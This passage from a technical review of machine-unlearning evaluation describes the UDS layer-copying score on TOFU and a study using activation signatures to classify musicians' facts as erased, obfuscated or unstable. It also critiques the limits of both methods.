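The control is a model trained without the forget data. Let $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ be the drop in the correct answer's log-probability after copying from the unlearned model, and $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ the drop after copying from the control. The score for each layer is

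$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_{\text{ret}}}$$

limited to values between 0 (intact) and 1 (erased). If copying from the control lowers the log-probability by 2 and copying from the unlearned model lowers it by 0.5, the score is 0.25. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to layers with a larger $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ and leaves out those where it is negligible.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on TOFU's fictitious authors, for which such control models exist. Among Llama models with 1 billion parameters, UDS was 0.153 for one that had not seen 10% of the forget data, 0.496 for one that had not seen half of it, and 1 for the control. They also tested how well 20 measures could distinguish 30 models trained on the forget data from 30 trained without it. The AUC was 0.971 for UDS, 0.927 for a measure based on the logit lens, and only 0.648 for CKA. CKA's low AUC agrees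 with the earlier calculation that deleting one component among many hardly changes CKA.

Displacement can still distort UDS. If an unlearned model's activations have shifted so far that the original model can no longer process them, the drop may exceed that of the control. Because the score is capped at 1, this case looks the same as complete erasure. Reporting the uncapped ratio would reveal such cases, and subtracting the average shift before copying the activations would show whether the information is still there.

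### Measuring leakage and persistence together

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tried to measure both a model's visible behaviour and its remaining knowledge. They made language models unlearn facts about 11 musicians. For each musician, they computed an *activation signature*, the average activation on prompts about that person minus the average of random noise. They suppressed the component of the model's activations along this signature, then trained an adapter to reproduce the resulting refusals.

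They measure leakage as the percentage of prompts for which the model names the musician. They measure persistence with a ratio called EL10, which summarises how much probability the model gives the name in the first steps of its answer. They call the result "true erasure" if leakage is at most 5% and EL10 is below 1, "obfuscation" if leakage is at most 5% but EL10 is above 1, and "instability" if leakage is above 5%.

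| Model | Leakage | EL10 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.020 | True erasure |
| Llama 8B | 0% | 0.066 | True erasure |
| Llama 3B | 0% | 3.06 | Obfuscation |
| Qwen 8B | 3.33% | 11.03 | Obfuscation |
| Qwen 3B | 6.67% | 0.028 | Instability |

Measuring the probability of a name is useful because a model may come close to generating it without doing so. But EL10 is based on output probabilities, so it does not show what the hidden layers represent. The training also directly penalises the probability the model gives these names in its refusals, so a low EL10 may mean only that the model has learned to avoid the names.

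The researchers do not apply their categories consistently either. When they left out one part of the training objective for Llama 8B, leakage stayed at 0% and EL10 was 0.098. This is true erasure by their thresholds, but they call it obfuscation.

The signatures could provide the missing internal measurement. A researcher could project the unlearned model's activations onto a musician's signature and compare prompts about that musician with prompts about others. Each signature would have to come from the difference between musicians, because a direction that separates text about one person from random noise might respond to any normal text.

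Mahmood and colleagues tested each model only once and used low-precision weights. They did not try to recover the facts through jailbreaks or further training, so models they classify as having truly erased a musician may still contain knowledge that such tests would reveal.
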